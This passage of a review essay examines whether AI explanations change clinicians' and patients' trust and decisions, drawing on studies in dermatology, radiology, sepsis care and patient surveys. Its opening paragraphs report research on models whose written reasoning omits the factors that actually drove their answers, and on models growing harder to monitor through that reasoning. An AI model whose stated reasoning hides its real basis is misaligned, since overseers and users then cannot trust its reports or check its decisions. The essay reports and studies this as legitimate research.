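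More recent work has examined whether a reader of a model's reasoning could detect the factors that matter. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research in which models appeared faithful but omitted key factors from their reasoning, at rates that varied sharply between model families. It also cites a finding that a model's internal reasoning text may be more faithful than the output users see. If so, products that hide that text may be withholding the better explanation.

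Newer models may write out less of their reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team is finding it feasible to translate a model's internal activity into text, but does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

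Users seem unlikely to notice whether an explanation is faithful. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people saw responses one at a time and rated those with unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as those with faithful ones. Displayed reasoning can still be useful as an argument, because a doctor can check what it states about a lesion even if something else led the model to its conclusion.

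## Experiments with clinicians: explained against unexplained AI

In experiments, explanations have sometimes raised clinicians' trust ratings but have rarely improved their decisions by much. In principle, clinicians should gain more from explanations than lay users, because they know enough to check them. Many of the studies are small, since few specialists have time to take part.

### Dermatologists and melanoma

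Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested a program much like the one in the lesion example. It detects features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge, and outputs "melanoma" if it finds at least two signs of the disease. The written reasons are therefore part of how the program reaches its output, but a post hoc method produces the outlines that show where each feature lies.

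The researchers had 116 clinicians judge about 15 images each in three rounds, at least two weeks apart. The clinicians worked alone in the first round, saw the program's diagnosis in the second, and saw both the diagnosis and the explanation in the third.

| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Average trust in the program's decisions, out of 10 | – | 6.7 | 6.95 |
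| Agreement with the program | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the program was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The diagnosis alone improved accuracy by about six percentage points, and the explanation added less than one, which could easily be chance. Agreement with the program rose significantly overall. The estimated rise was larger when the program was wrong, but very uncertain, with an interval from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9.

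In the study by Chanda and colleagues, explanations raised the average trust rating by only about 0.23 points, or 3.5%, although the paper reports a 17.5% increase. The larger figure appears to be an average of the percentage changes in individual ratings, which gives extra weight to ratings that started low. For example, if one rating rises from 2 to 4 (+100%) and another falls from 8 to 6 (−25%), the average percentage change is +37.5%, but the average rating is still 5.

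Every clinician saw the explanations in the third and last round, after using the program once and seeing the same images twice. Even the small rise in trust might therefore have happened without any explanation.

In the third round, clinicians also learned whether the program had found strong evidence for its diagnosis. Their average trust was 6.95 when it had and 6.96 when it had not, although calibrated trust would have been lower for the uncertain diagnoses.

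Clinicians with more experience in dermoscopy, the magnified examination of skin, gained slightly more accuracy from the explanations (a correlation of 0.2). This fits the idea that explanations help people who can check them. Those who rarely performed dermoscopy did best with the AI's diagnosis alone, and their accuracy fell the most when they also saw explanations.

### Sleep scorers and general practitioners

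Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, used a more realistic task but only eight participants, all professional sleep scorers. The scorers marked arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that help doctors diagnose sleep apnoea, in about three hours of sleep recordings from each of four patients. In the black-box version, the AI only marked likely arousals. The transparent version also showed its confidence, its decision threshold and a feature attribution. The scorers overwhelmingly favoured transparency, and seven of the eight were willing to adopt the system with minor changes or none. They gave these opinions in a questionnaire at the end, after using both versions, so they could probably guess which one the researchers hoped they would prefer.

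The effect on performance is hard to judge because each version came with a different patient's recording. To adjust for this, the researchers divided the scorers' F1 scores by the AI's F1 score on the same recording. The F1 score accounts for both missed events and false alarms, and equals 1 for perfect marking.

| When the AI's suggestions appeared | Version | AI alone | Scorers with AI | Ratio |
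|---|---|---|---|---|
| After scorers had marked the recording themselves | Black box | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| After scorers had marked the recording themselves | Transparent | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| From the start | Black box | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| From the start | Transparent | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.84 |

When scorers used the AI to review their own work, the ratio was 30% higher with the transparent version. Their scores were only 13% higher, and the rest of the increase was because the AI did worse on that patient. When scorers had the AI from the start, their scores were lower with the transparent version.

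The scores in the table also depend on which answers count as correct, and the researchers took those answers from the same annotations they had used to train the AI. When scores were measured against a consensus of human scorers instead, reviewing with the AI left the average at 0.57. The scorers generally added more events with the transparent version, but on average they could not reliably tell the AI's correct suggestions from its wrong ones.

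One of the explanations, a chart, ranked breathing and pulse signals as the AI's most important inputs, although scoring guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain-wave signal. The attribution method may have distorted the ranking, but either way, the chart gave scorers who read it critically a reason for doubt. The scorers still favoured transparency.

How often a system is right may affect trust more than the format of its explanations. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, gave 22 general practitioners a conversational AI that made either few or many wrong suggestions about lung disease. Average trust was 4.66 out of 5 for the more reliable version and 2.72 for the less reliable one, a gap of 1.94 points. Trust differed by at most 1.15 points across the four explanation formats, and was highest for highlighted text and lowest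 for tables.

The format had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy, but doctors chose from only three diagnoses and were right at least 95% of the time with every format, which left little room for improvement. Every doctor received explanations, so the experiment does not show whether any format was better than no explanation. The trust figures need some caution because the spread reported for the reliable version is almost the largest possible for an average of 4.66 on a five-point scale, and would require nearly every rating to be a 1 or a 5.

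### An agent that shows its steps

Some language models can use outside tools, such as literature searches, image analysis and clinical calculators. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o3 model with and without such tools. One case described a woman with poorly controlled asthma and a racing heartbeat. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the usual first treatment. With tools, it searched the medical guidelines, found that adenosine could dangerously narrow her airways, and switched to verapamil, the correct answer. A physician reading the output could see each step.

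Three physicians evaluated the models on 315 cases and preferred the tool-using model's reasoning in 84.1% of them. They most often credited the literature and guidelines it cited. In the 50 cases where they rejected its reasoning, the most common complaint was that the reasoning was circular (21 cases).

The physicians also ranked three models' final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. They put the tool-using model first in 48.9% of cases, the same model without tools in 32.1% and the older GPT-4o in 19.0%.

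| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 34.9% | 22.2% |
| Right answers that physicians ranked first | 95.4% | 47.1% |
| Wrong answers that physicians ranked first | 23.9% | 27.4% |

Yan and colleagues call the last row over-reliance, but it is not directly comparable with over-reliance in other experiments. Physicians had to rank one of the three answers first even if all were wrong, and they did not have to follow any of them. Still, when they ranked the tool-using model's answer first, it was wrong in 49 of 154 cases, so trusting it would have misled them almost a third of the time.

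The tool-using model was also right more often, which may explain much of the preference for it. The researchers did not show any physicians the same answers with the steps hidden, so they could not isolate the effect of seeing the steps. They chose o3, already an old model by 2026, because newer models hide many of these steps from users.

### Studies in which trust stayed the same or fell

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and a doctor training in obstetrics estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. They did this first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well, which compared parts of the scan with parts of images from the model's training data. The model's estimate reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. The explanation reduced it further to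 14.3, but this change was not statistically significant.

When explanations appeared, agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1. Weight of advice rose from 0.65 to 0.71. None of these changes was statistically significant, but with ten participants, the study could have detected only large effects.

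The averages also hide large differences between clinicians. One agreed with the model on 49% of images without explanations and 98% with them. Another went from 97% down to 69%, and two agreed with it every time, with and without explanations. Some wrote that the explanations helped them, while others found them confusing. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict whose estimates would improve. A system with no average effect could therefore still change how some of a hospital's staff work, and the hospital might not know in advance which ones.

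Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, had 20 radiologists, including three trainees, assess seven lung scans each, first alone and then with AI. All of them saw where the AI had found nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, and whether it judged each one malignant. Half also saw an explanation listing each nodule's characteristics, such as its size and the shape of its margin. Over the seven scans, trust fell significantly in the group with explanations and did not change significantly in the other group.

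Some radiologists had noticed that the AI gave different malignancy predictions for nodules with similar listed characteristics. Ewals and colleagues suggest that the loss of trust may have been appropriate, because the model may have performed inconsistently. However, two expert radiologists, not the AI, had written the lists of characteristics. The participants did not know this, and the AI may have used features of the scan that the lists did not mention. The participants may have been right that the lists did not account for the predictions, but this does not show that the predictions were wrong.

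The explanations did not significantly change how often radiologists followed the AI. Across both groups, the radiologists changed the number of nodules they reported in 27 of 140 assessments, their estimate of malignancy in 32 and their advice on follow-up in 12. With so few changes and only ten people per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

In 2020, Diprose and colleagues surveyed 170 physicians about an imaginary program that calculated the risk of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports that 88% preferred a program with explanations, and that explainability was strongly associated with trust. But the explanation method did not change what physicians intended to do. *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms* points out that the survey used intended behaviour as a proxy for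 trust, so its "trust" was closer to reliance, and the physicians made no real decisions.

In the question that produced the 88% figure, physicians also did not have to choose between an explained program and a more accurate one without explanations. Some might have answered differently if the explained program missed more clots.

### Biased and unsafe advice

One of the main reasons to give clinicians explanations is to help them catch bad advice. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations do this in a randomised experiment (*JAMA*, 2023). They had 457 hospital clinicians diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI's predictions came from a normal model and others from a deliberately biased one, which might, for instance, diagnose pneumonia in any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians saw only the predictions,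 and the rest also saw heat maps of the regions of the X-rays that had influenced the model.

Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The normal model improved their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with heat maps explaining its output. The biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. The heat maps may have reduced the harm by about two points, but this difference was not significant, and its interval ran from 2.7 points of extra harm to 7.2 points of benefit.

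A heat map shows only which parts of an image influenced a model's output, so it could not reveal that age had determined the diagnosis. A written rule might have exposed the bias. However, Nicolson and colleagues cite work on choosing antidepressants in which explanations of a model's wrong predictions made clinicians' treatment decisions worse.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 19 intensive-care doctors treated a mannequin for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while wearing glasses that recorded where they looked. The doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. An AI then recommended safe or unsafe doses, along with four explanations, and the doctors could revise their choices.

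The doctors looked at the AI's screen more often when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (brief pauses of the eyes) against 704 for safe advice. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, a difference that was not significant. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few participants to detect such a difference, so the doctors may have consulted the explanations slightly more when the advice seemed wrong.

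For the blood-pressure drug, the doctors' final doses were much further from the AI's recommendation when it was unsafe (a difference of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, against 0.04 when it was safe). They may have seen that the dose was wrong for the patient without needing an explanation. All the doctors received explanations, so the experiment cannot show how they would have done without them. Looking at an explanation is also an imperfect measure of attention to it, because an expert might need only a glance to dismiss a poor one.

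### Why ratings and behaviour diverge

After the sepsis experiment, doctors rated the explanations as useful, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. But those who rated an explanation more highly had not looked at it more. In an earlier dosing experiment, the same team had also found that usefulness ratings poorly predicted what doctors prescribed. Clinicians can also rely on AI advice more than their stated opinions suggest, as in X-ray experiments where they expressed doubts about the advice but followed it anyway.

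One reason is that clinicians usually rate their trust in the system as a whole, but make each decision about one patient. A radiologist may trust an AI that finds an extra nodule but leave the follow-up plan unchanged, because she has already found a larger, more suspicious nodule. Another radiologist may doubt the same AI and still accept the nodule, because she can now see it herself.

Clinicians also tend to keep their first answer, which limits how much any change in trust can affect decisions. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists classified images of skin lesions before and after receiving AI advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched in 10% of cases (139 of 1,384). When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they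 kept it in 86% of cases. AI support improved average accuracy by 1%.

Self-reported trust had some influence in that study. Dermatologists who were more inclined to trust technology reported more trust in the AI and relied on it slightly more. More experienced dermatologists relied on it less. Küper and colleagues did not compare explained with unexplained advice, but their results suggest that an explanation could noticeably raise experienced doctors' trust yet change few diagnoses.

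Explanations may also make clinicians more confident in their own judgement rather than in the AI. Clinicians in the ultrasound study became slightly more confident in their own estimates when they saw explanations (from 3.33 to 3.39 out of 5), but their trust in the model did not rise. Dermatologists in the melanoma study also became more confident in their diagnoses without becoming significantly more accurate. Doctors who are surer of their own judgement have less reason to change it, so this confidence could offset any extra trust in the AI.

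People may not notice what has influenced them. Kraft and colleagues describe a study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate and more receptive to AI advice when the explanation pointed to features of the image than when it compared the image with typical cases. The radiologists were largely unaware of this effect, so a questionnaire could hardly have detected it.

Clinicians' ratings may also reflect views they held before seeing any explanation. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that the model's clinical performance and clinicians' initial attitudes mattered more for successful use than the explanation's design. The researchers suspected that some participants had rushed through the questionnaire, and argued that some clinicians need considerable time to understand a model well enough to trust it.

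The ultrasound study is a partial exception to the gap between ratings and behaviour. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to have their errors fall, with a correlation of −0.74 between the helpfulness rating and the change in error. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that participants knew whether the explanations helped them. This could be true, but a correlation among ten people can depend heavily on one or two of them.

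### Agreement with the clinician's own view

In the melanoma study, average trust in the program's decision was 7.55 out of 10 when a clinician's diagnosis matched it and 4.80 when it did not. This 2.75-point gap is about twelve times the 0.23-point rise in trust from the round without explanations to the last round, which included them. Clinicians agreed with the program slightly more often in the last round, but this would account for only about 0.07 points of the rise.

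Part of the gap is reasonable, because agreement between two partly independent judges is evidence that both are right. Suppose a clinician is right about 66% of lesions and the program about 81%, much as in this study, and that their mistakes are unrelated. For 100 lesions this gives:

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician and program agree | 53 | 6 |
| Clinician and program disagree | 28 | 13 |

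The program is right in about 90% of the cases where it and the clinician agree, and in 68% of those where they disagree. The clinician should trust it less after a disagreement, but still think it more likely to be right than she is. If she is especially sure about a lesion, she has more reason to overrule it. An average trust rating of 4.80 suggests that many clinicians discounted the program more than these figures justify, although a trust rating is not a probability.

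Trust can also produce agreement, because clinicians made their diagnosis after seeing the program's, and those who trusted it may have adopted its answer. The questions about diagnosis and trust are also very similar. A doctor who has just diagnosed a harmless mole can hardly report complete trust in the program's diagnosis of melanoma without contradicting herself.

Clinicians seem to trust an AI more when its reasons match their own, though this matters less than whether its conclusions match. When clinicians and the program both diagnosed melanoma, trust was somewhat higher where their reasons overlapped more (a correlation of 0.23). When both diagnosed a harmless mole, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.10). Chanda and colleagues suggest that this was because the program often described such moles as "melanoma simulators" (moles that resemble melanoma), a reason many clinicians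 did not accept. In the ultrasound study, the researchers also suspect that some clinicians lost trust because the model's explanations did not match how they estimated age themselves.

An explanation could therefore raise trust most when it gives clinicians little new information. If a doctor already suspects melanoma because of grey patterns, she learns little from a program that highlights the same patterns, and both may be wrong for the same reason. An unfamiliar reason could teach her more if it is sound, but she is more likely to reject it. Designers face a similar choice. Chanda's team trained their program to use features that dermatologists already recognise, and they accept that it may miss patterns that people have not noticed.

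## Clinicians' trust in an AI's explanation and in a physician's

The little evidence available does not clearly show that clinicians find a colleague's explanation more convincing than an AI's. When physicians received identical advice labeled as coming from either a radiologist or an AI, arrows on the image raised their ratings by similar amounts under both labels. We might expect a colleague's explanation to be more convincing because clinicians seem to trust reasons more when they match their own, and two doctors assessing a lesion have probably learned the same signs of cancer.

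Unlike clinicians, most patients cannot judge the medical content of a doctor's or an algorithm's explanation. Patients tend to trust doctors more than algorithms, partly because they think they understand how doctors decide. A short account of how an algorithm works can narrow that gap.

### Identical advice under two labels

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest test with physicians, based on answers from 222 of them in the US and Canada. Nearly half were radiologists, and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors often read chest X-rays but have less training in it.

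Each physician read eight chest X-rays online. Every X-ray came with a short patient history and advice consisting of written findings and a diagnosis. The researchers told about half of the physicians that the advice came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and the others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. They described both as performing as well as experts. In fact, a radiologist on the research team had prepared all the advice, all of which was correct. On four of the eight X-rays, chosen at random for each physician, arrows pointed to the area that had led to the diagnosis. The researchers later dropped two X-rays from the analysis because neither had appeared with arrows.

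The physicians answered four questions about each piece of advice, on scales from 1 to 7: how much they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source, and whether they would consult it again. Gaube and colleagues averaged the answers into a rating of the advice's quality, so only a quarter of the score comes from a direct question about trust.

| | Change in rated quality, out of 7 | 95% interval | p |
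|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows on the image | +0.25 | 0.11 to 0.39 | .001 |
| AI label instead of radiologist label | +0.03 | −0.19 to 0.25 | .771 |
| Extra effect of arrows when the label was AI | −0.07 | −0.27 to 0.12 | .454 |

The arrows raised ratings slightly, and the label made no reliable difference. According to the paper's abstract, physicians rated AI advice more highly than human advice, but these figures do not support that. The last row is the most relevant to comparing an AI's explanation with a physician's. In a statistical model of this kind, 0.25 is the effect of arrows on ratings of the radiologist's advice, and the effect on ratings of the AI's advice is 0.25 − 0.07, or 0.18. The interval is wide enough that arrows might have raised ratings of the AI's advice slightly more than ratings of the radiologist's, or hardly at all.

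The experiment also measured reliance, which the researchers called accuracy. Physicians gave their diagnosis by stating whether they agreed with the advice, and the advice was always right, so anyone who accepted it was correct. Arrows raised this score by 5.66% among the internal and emergency physicians and by 3.41% among the radiologists, though the radiologists' increase could be due to chance. The radiologists accepted most of the advice even without arrows, which left little room for a larger increase.

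The label affected reliance somewhat more than ratings. Without arrows, the odds that a physician would accept the advice were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from the radiologist. Arrows multiplied the odds by 2.3 for the radiologist's advice but only by about 1.3 for the AI's. The difference between these effects was not significant (p = .139), and neither group of physicians, considered separately, relied significantly more on the AI. Still, these results do not suggest that physicians needed an explanation more from the AI than from a colleague.

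Radiologists also felt more confident in their own diagnoses, by 0.32 points on a 7-point scale, when the advice carried the AI label. Gaube and colleagues suggest that radiologists may assume an AI examines images differently from a person, and so see its agreement as a more valuable confirmation.

The arrows explained little, since they showed where to look but not why the area indicated a particular disease. Even the advice without arrows included written findings, which many people would count as reasons. The physicians had also never met Dr. Johnson, so the experiment tested the effect of a name on a screen, without most of what a doctor knows about a colleague they work with.

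### When some of the advice is wrong

Two years earlier, the same team had found more distrust of the AI. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 265 physicians read the same kind of X-rays, again with advice labelled as coming from an AI or a radiologist. The advice came without arrows, and two of the eight pieces were wrong. The radiologists rated the advice about half a point higher when they thought another radiologist had written it. The internal medicine and emergency physicians showed no significant preference.

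Radiologists still followed advice labeled as coming from an AI, despite rating it lower. Both they and the other physicians made far more correct diagnoses with correct advice than with wrong advice, and labeling the advice as an AI's or a radiologist's had no significant effect on how often they were correct. Two of the cases came with wrong advice, and 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians misdiagnosed both.

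The two experiments allow a rough comparison of how physicians rated correct advice without arrows:

| Label | 2021, when some of the other advice was wrong | 2023, when all the advice was right |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 4.96 | 5.28 |
| Radiologist | 5.28 | 5.26 |

Physicians seem to have rated the AI lower because of its mistakes on other cases, while forgiving the radiologist for the same mistakes. Gaube and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that people are less willing to forgive an algorithm's error than a person's. However, the researchers used different samples and did not randomly assign physicians to the two experiments, so the experiments may have differed in other ways. If the pattern is real, physicians' trust in at least one of the advisers was badly calibrated, because two errors in eight cases are equally strong evidence against either.

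These experiments did not test what happens when a colleague gives wrong advice and explains it. The 2021 advice came without arrows, and all of the 2023 advice was correct, so nobody saw a wrong diagnosis with an arrow pointing at the supposed evidence. Such an arrow might have helped physicians notice that the evidence was missing, or it might have persuaded them that it was there.

### Other doctors' doses and an AI's

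In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) compared the influence of an AI with that of other doctors' past decisions. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to treat patients with sepsis on a computer by choosing a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. Each doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each: the patient's data alone, the data plus the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the data plus an AI's recommended doses, and the data plus the AI's doses with an explanation.

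| What the doctor saw besides the patient's data | Average change in fluid (ml per hour) | Average change in blood-pressure drug (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes are relative to what doctors prescribed for the same patients without help. The AI's advice shifted prescriptions significantly with or without an explanation, and the explanation did not add to its influence. Seeing other doctors' doses did not shift prescriptions significantly.

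This comparison does not show that doctors trust an AI more than they trust their peers, because the two sources gave different kinds of information. The AI recommended one dose of each treatment, whereas the peer information was a plot of the whole range of doses that other doctors had given. A range leaves a doctor more room to keep to the dose they had planned. One source's doses were also further than the other's from what the participants would have chosen, and more unusual advice has more scope to change a decision. Nagendran and colleagues accept that the two sources are not directly comparable for this reason.

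The plot also showed only what other doctors had done, not why. The experiment therefore compares other doctors' unexplained decisions with AI output that was sometimes explained, and does not test the effect of a colleague's explanation.

The AI's explanation was weak too. The system sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends the doses it has learned for each group. Its explanation listed the five measurements on which a patient was closest to their group's average. That list helps show why the AI put the patient in that group, but not why the dose suits the group. Some doctors said the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible.

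Afterwards, trainee doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at 2.22 out of 5, and consultants at 1.97. Both groups gave higher ratings to the idea of seeing the AI's and other doctors' doses together (2.98 and 2.39). They may have wanted a second opinion more than an explanation of the AI's dose.

### What patients think they understand

*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five experiments with 2,699 people on why the public resists medical AI. People tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work, a bias called the illusion of explanatory depth, and participants showed it about how doctors make decisions.

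Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020) describes the first experiment. Participants read that either a dermatologist or an algorithm would examine scans of their skin for cancer, and rated how well they understood the process. They then explained the process in writing and rated their understanding again. The average rating for the doctor fell from 5.08 to 4.52 out of 7, while the rating for the algorithm started at 3.99 and hardly changed. Participants had initially overestimated their understanding of the doctor's process more than the algorithm's.

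Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, found a larger drop with 400 people and a different task, diagnosing disease from MRI scans. One group rated their understanding of the process straight away, and another first tried to explain it.

| Average felt understanding, out of 7 | Radiologist | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Without having to explain first | 4.69 | 3.17 |
| After trying to explain | 2.94 | 2.61 |

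Most of the radiologist's advantage disappeared once people had tried to describe what a radiologist does. Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would do the job themselves and assume another human does it much the same way. To test this, they asked some participants to list fundamental ways in which they differed from a radiologist. This reduced felt understanding of the radiologist from 4.17 to 3.25, about the same level as for the algorithm. Listing differences from an algorithm had no significant effect, presumably because people had not been comparing themselves with it.

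The same team measured trust only in a job-recruitment scenario, where this false sense of understanding led people to trust a recruiter's decision more than an algorithm's. In *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI*, Gong, Tang and Peng (2024) studied a fairly mechanical medical task. They asked 200 patients at a hospital in western China whether a pharmacist or a robot should prepare their infusions. Although the patients learned that both options were free and performed about equally well, 187 chose the pharmacist. Average trust was 5.07 out of 7 for pharmacists and 3.95 for robots.

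In one of the later experiments, people also felt they understood the pharmacist better than the robot (5.24 against 4.41). But on a three-question quiz about the process, they averaged 1.14 correct answers for the pharmacist and 0.95 for the robot. With three options per question, someone guessing would have got one right on average, so people knew next to nothing about either process.

### Explaining the algorithm to patients

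If patients distrust algorithms partly because they feel they don't understand how they work, an explanation should increase trust in an algorithm more than trust in a doctor. Cadario and colleagues tested this by showing some participants a single diagram of how a doctor or an algorithm checks a mole. One version based the check on the mole's asymmetry, border, colour and diameter. Another showed the algorithm comparing a photograph with libraries of harmless and cancerous moles.

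In one experiment, the diagram raised people's willingness to use the algorithm from 4.61 to 5.31 out of 7, which closed the gap with a doctor (5.18 without a diagram and 5.32 with one). In another, the explanation raised willingness to use the algorithm from 4.66 to 5.49 and willingness to use a doctor from 5.73 to 6.07, so the gap roughly halved.

The researchers also tested an explanation outside the laboratory, with Google advertisements for a skin-cancer app. One advertisement stated that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous, and the other that it checks how similar they are to cancerous moles in shape, size and colour. People clicked on the first 3.29% of the time and on the second 6.36% of the time, over about 14,000 appearances in total. These were real choices rather than answers about an imaginary appointment, but clicking on an advertisement indicates interest in an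 app, not trust in its diagnosis. The second advertisement also had a longer and more specific headline, which could have attracted people for other reasons.

Gong and colleagues found a similar effect with an informed-consent form that explained the process. With the form, participants' sense that they understood the robot rose from 3.72 to 5.19, while the smaller rise for the pharmacist was not significant. In their statistical model, people's weaker sense of understanding the robot accounted for 0.74 points of its disadvantage in trust without the form, but only 0.20 points with it. Participants rated their understanding and their trust in the same questionnaire, so people may have felt that they understood the robot because they already trusted it.

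None of these explanations helped patients tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one, because they described only the general method. The diagram would have looked the same if the app missed half of all melanomas. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024) found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that people can feel they understand an algorithm merely because they believe an explanation is available, even if they never read it. They also found that this feeling can lead people to rely on the algorithm without good reason.

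People's trust in doctors may be no better founded than their trust in algorithms. A patient who prefers a dermatologist because she thinks she knows how dermatologists work is relying on an illusion of understanding, although she may also have better reasons, such as the doctor's training or past care. An explanation that raises trust in an accurate algorithm to the level of trust in a doctor could therefore correct an unfair comparison, or it could leave patients wrongly believing that they understand both.

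### The double-standard argument

Doctors often cannot fully explain their own decisions. Abgrall and colleagues give the example of admitting patients to intensive care, which can depend on intuition or implicit bias. The doctor's stated reasons are then a post hoc explanation, much like a heat map used to explain an AI's output, and may not match what produced the decision.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use this similarity to argue against holding AI to a higher standard. They write mainly about judges and officials. A judge may settle on the outcome that seems fair and then look for a precedent that supports it, and people accept a few sentences about her reasons without asking for a record of what happened in her brain. Some people who propose AI regulation, by contrast, want access to a system's inner workings, even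 if this means using a less accurate system. Zerilli and colleagues think the standard should depend on the stakes, not on whether a person or a machine decides.

Zerilli and colleagues think an explanation of an algorithm's output is usually sufficient if it gives the factors that counted and their weight, or what would have changed the result. These are feature attributions and counterfactuals, the post hoc methods that Rudin rejects for high-stakes decisions. But Zerilli and colleagues think regulators would probably be justified in expecting more of AI if it became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

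In medicine, the argument that physicians' decisions can be opaque too goes back to London, who wrote that the opacity of machine learning is "not radically different from routine aspects of medical decision-making" (quoted in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*). *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a review of 44 publications, calls this a major argument against requiring explanations by default. Of the 44 publications, 27 held that explanations should not be required by default, and 17 held that clinical AI must be explainable.

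*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) applies the same reasoning to explanations that cause harm. Human explanations are also often biased and encourage overconfidence, and doctors still rely on them when the stakes are high. But doctors might be wrong to rely on them so much. The physicians who followed a radiologist's wrong advice as readily as an AI's would have benefited from being more suspicious of both, so doctors could also be consistent by holding their colleagues to a higher standard.

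The public seems to expect more explanation from algorithms than from people, though only slightly more in medicine. *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box* describes experiments in which people rated how far a decision-maker should have to explain itself. The average was 5.77 out of 7 for a diagnostic algorithm and 5.43 for a radiologist. The gap was almost three times as large in recruitment, where the averages were 5.66 for an algorithm and 4.73 for a recruiter.

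### Training, accountability and the duty to explain

Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that opacity is riskier in AI than in people, even if both are equally opaque. Human minds developed slowly and in similar conditions, so their hidden reasoning is much alike. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals, so they can go wrong in ways nobody expects. For example, an AI system might diagnose cancer because there is a ruler beside the mole, which no dermatologist would do, even though dermatologists also have hunches whose basis is hidden.

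Medical training strengthens this reply, because it gives doctors a rough idea of what a radiologist studied and which mistakes radiologists tend to make. For example, disease behind the heart or at the top of the lungs is easy to miss on a chest X-ray, and doctors can learn to check those areas. Few doctors know as well where a particular algorithm fails.

However, two radiologists with similar training may overlook the same abnormality, so a colleague's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. An AI with different weaknesses could be a better check on a doctor's judgement, if the doctor has some idea what those weaknesses are. Hill's argument therefore supports telling doctors about a system's typical errors at least as much as it supports explaining each output.

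Another reply is that doctors are accountable. A doctor who makes a serious mistake can lose her job or face a lawsuit, which gives her a reason to be careful. Zerilli and colleagues answer that machines have no selfish motives that such penalties would need to restrain. This addresses dishonesty and laziness but not honest error, and it doesn't settle who is responsible for the harm. Blackman and Veerapen report the worry that clinicians could be liable for the failings of a system they cannot interpret. Opponents reply that doctors already use MRI scans without being able to explain how the scanner works. But doctors interpret MRI images themselves, whereas a diagnostic program does some of the interpretation for them.

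*Black-box assisted medical decisions* replies that doctors owe patients effective care that respects their dignity and autonomy, which requires being able to explain the diagnosis and the recommended treatment. A doctor who simply passes on a black box's answer cannot explain them. A doctor who weighs the AI's output against other evidence can still give her own reasons, although these may also be post hoc.

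### Questioning a colleague

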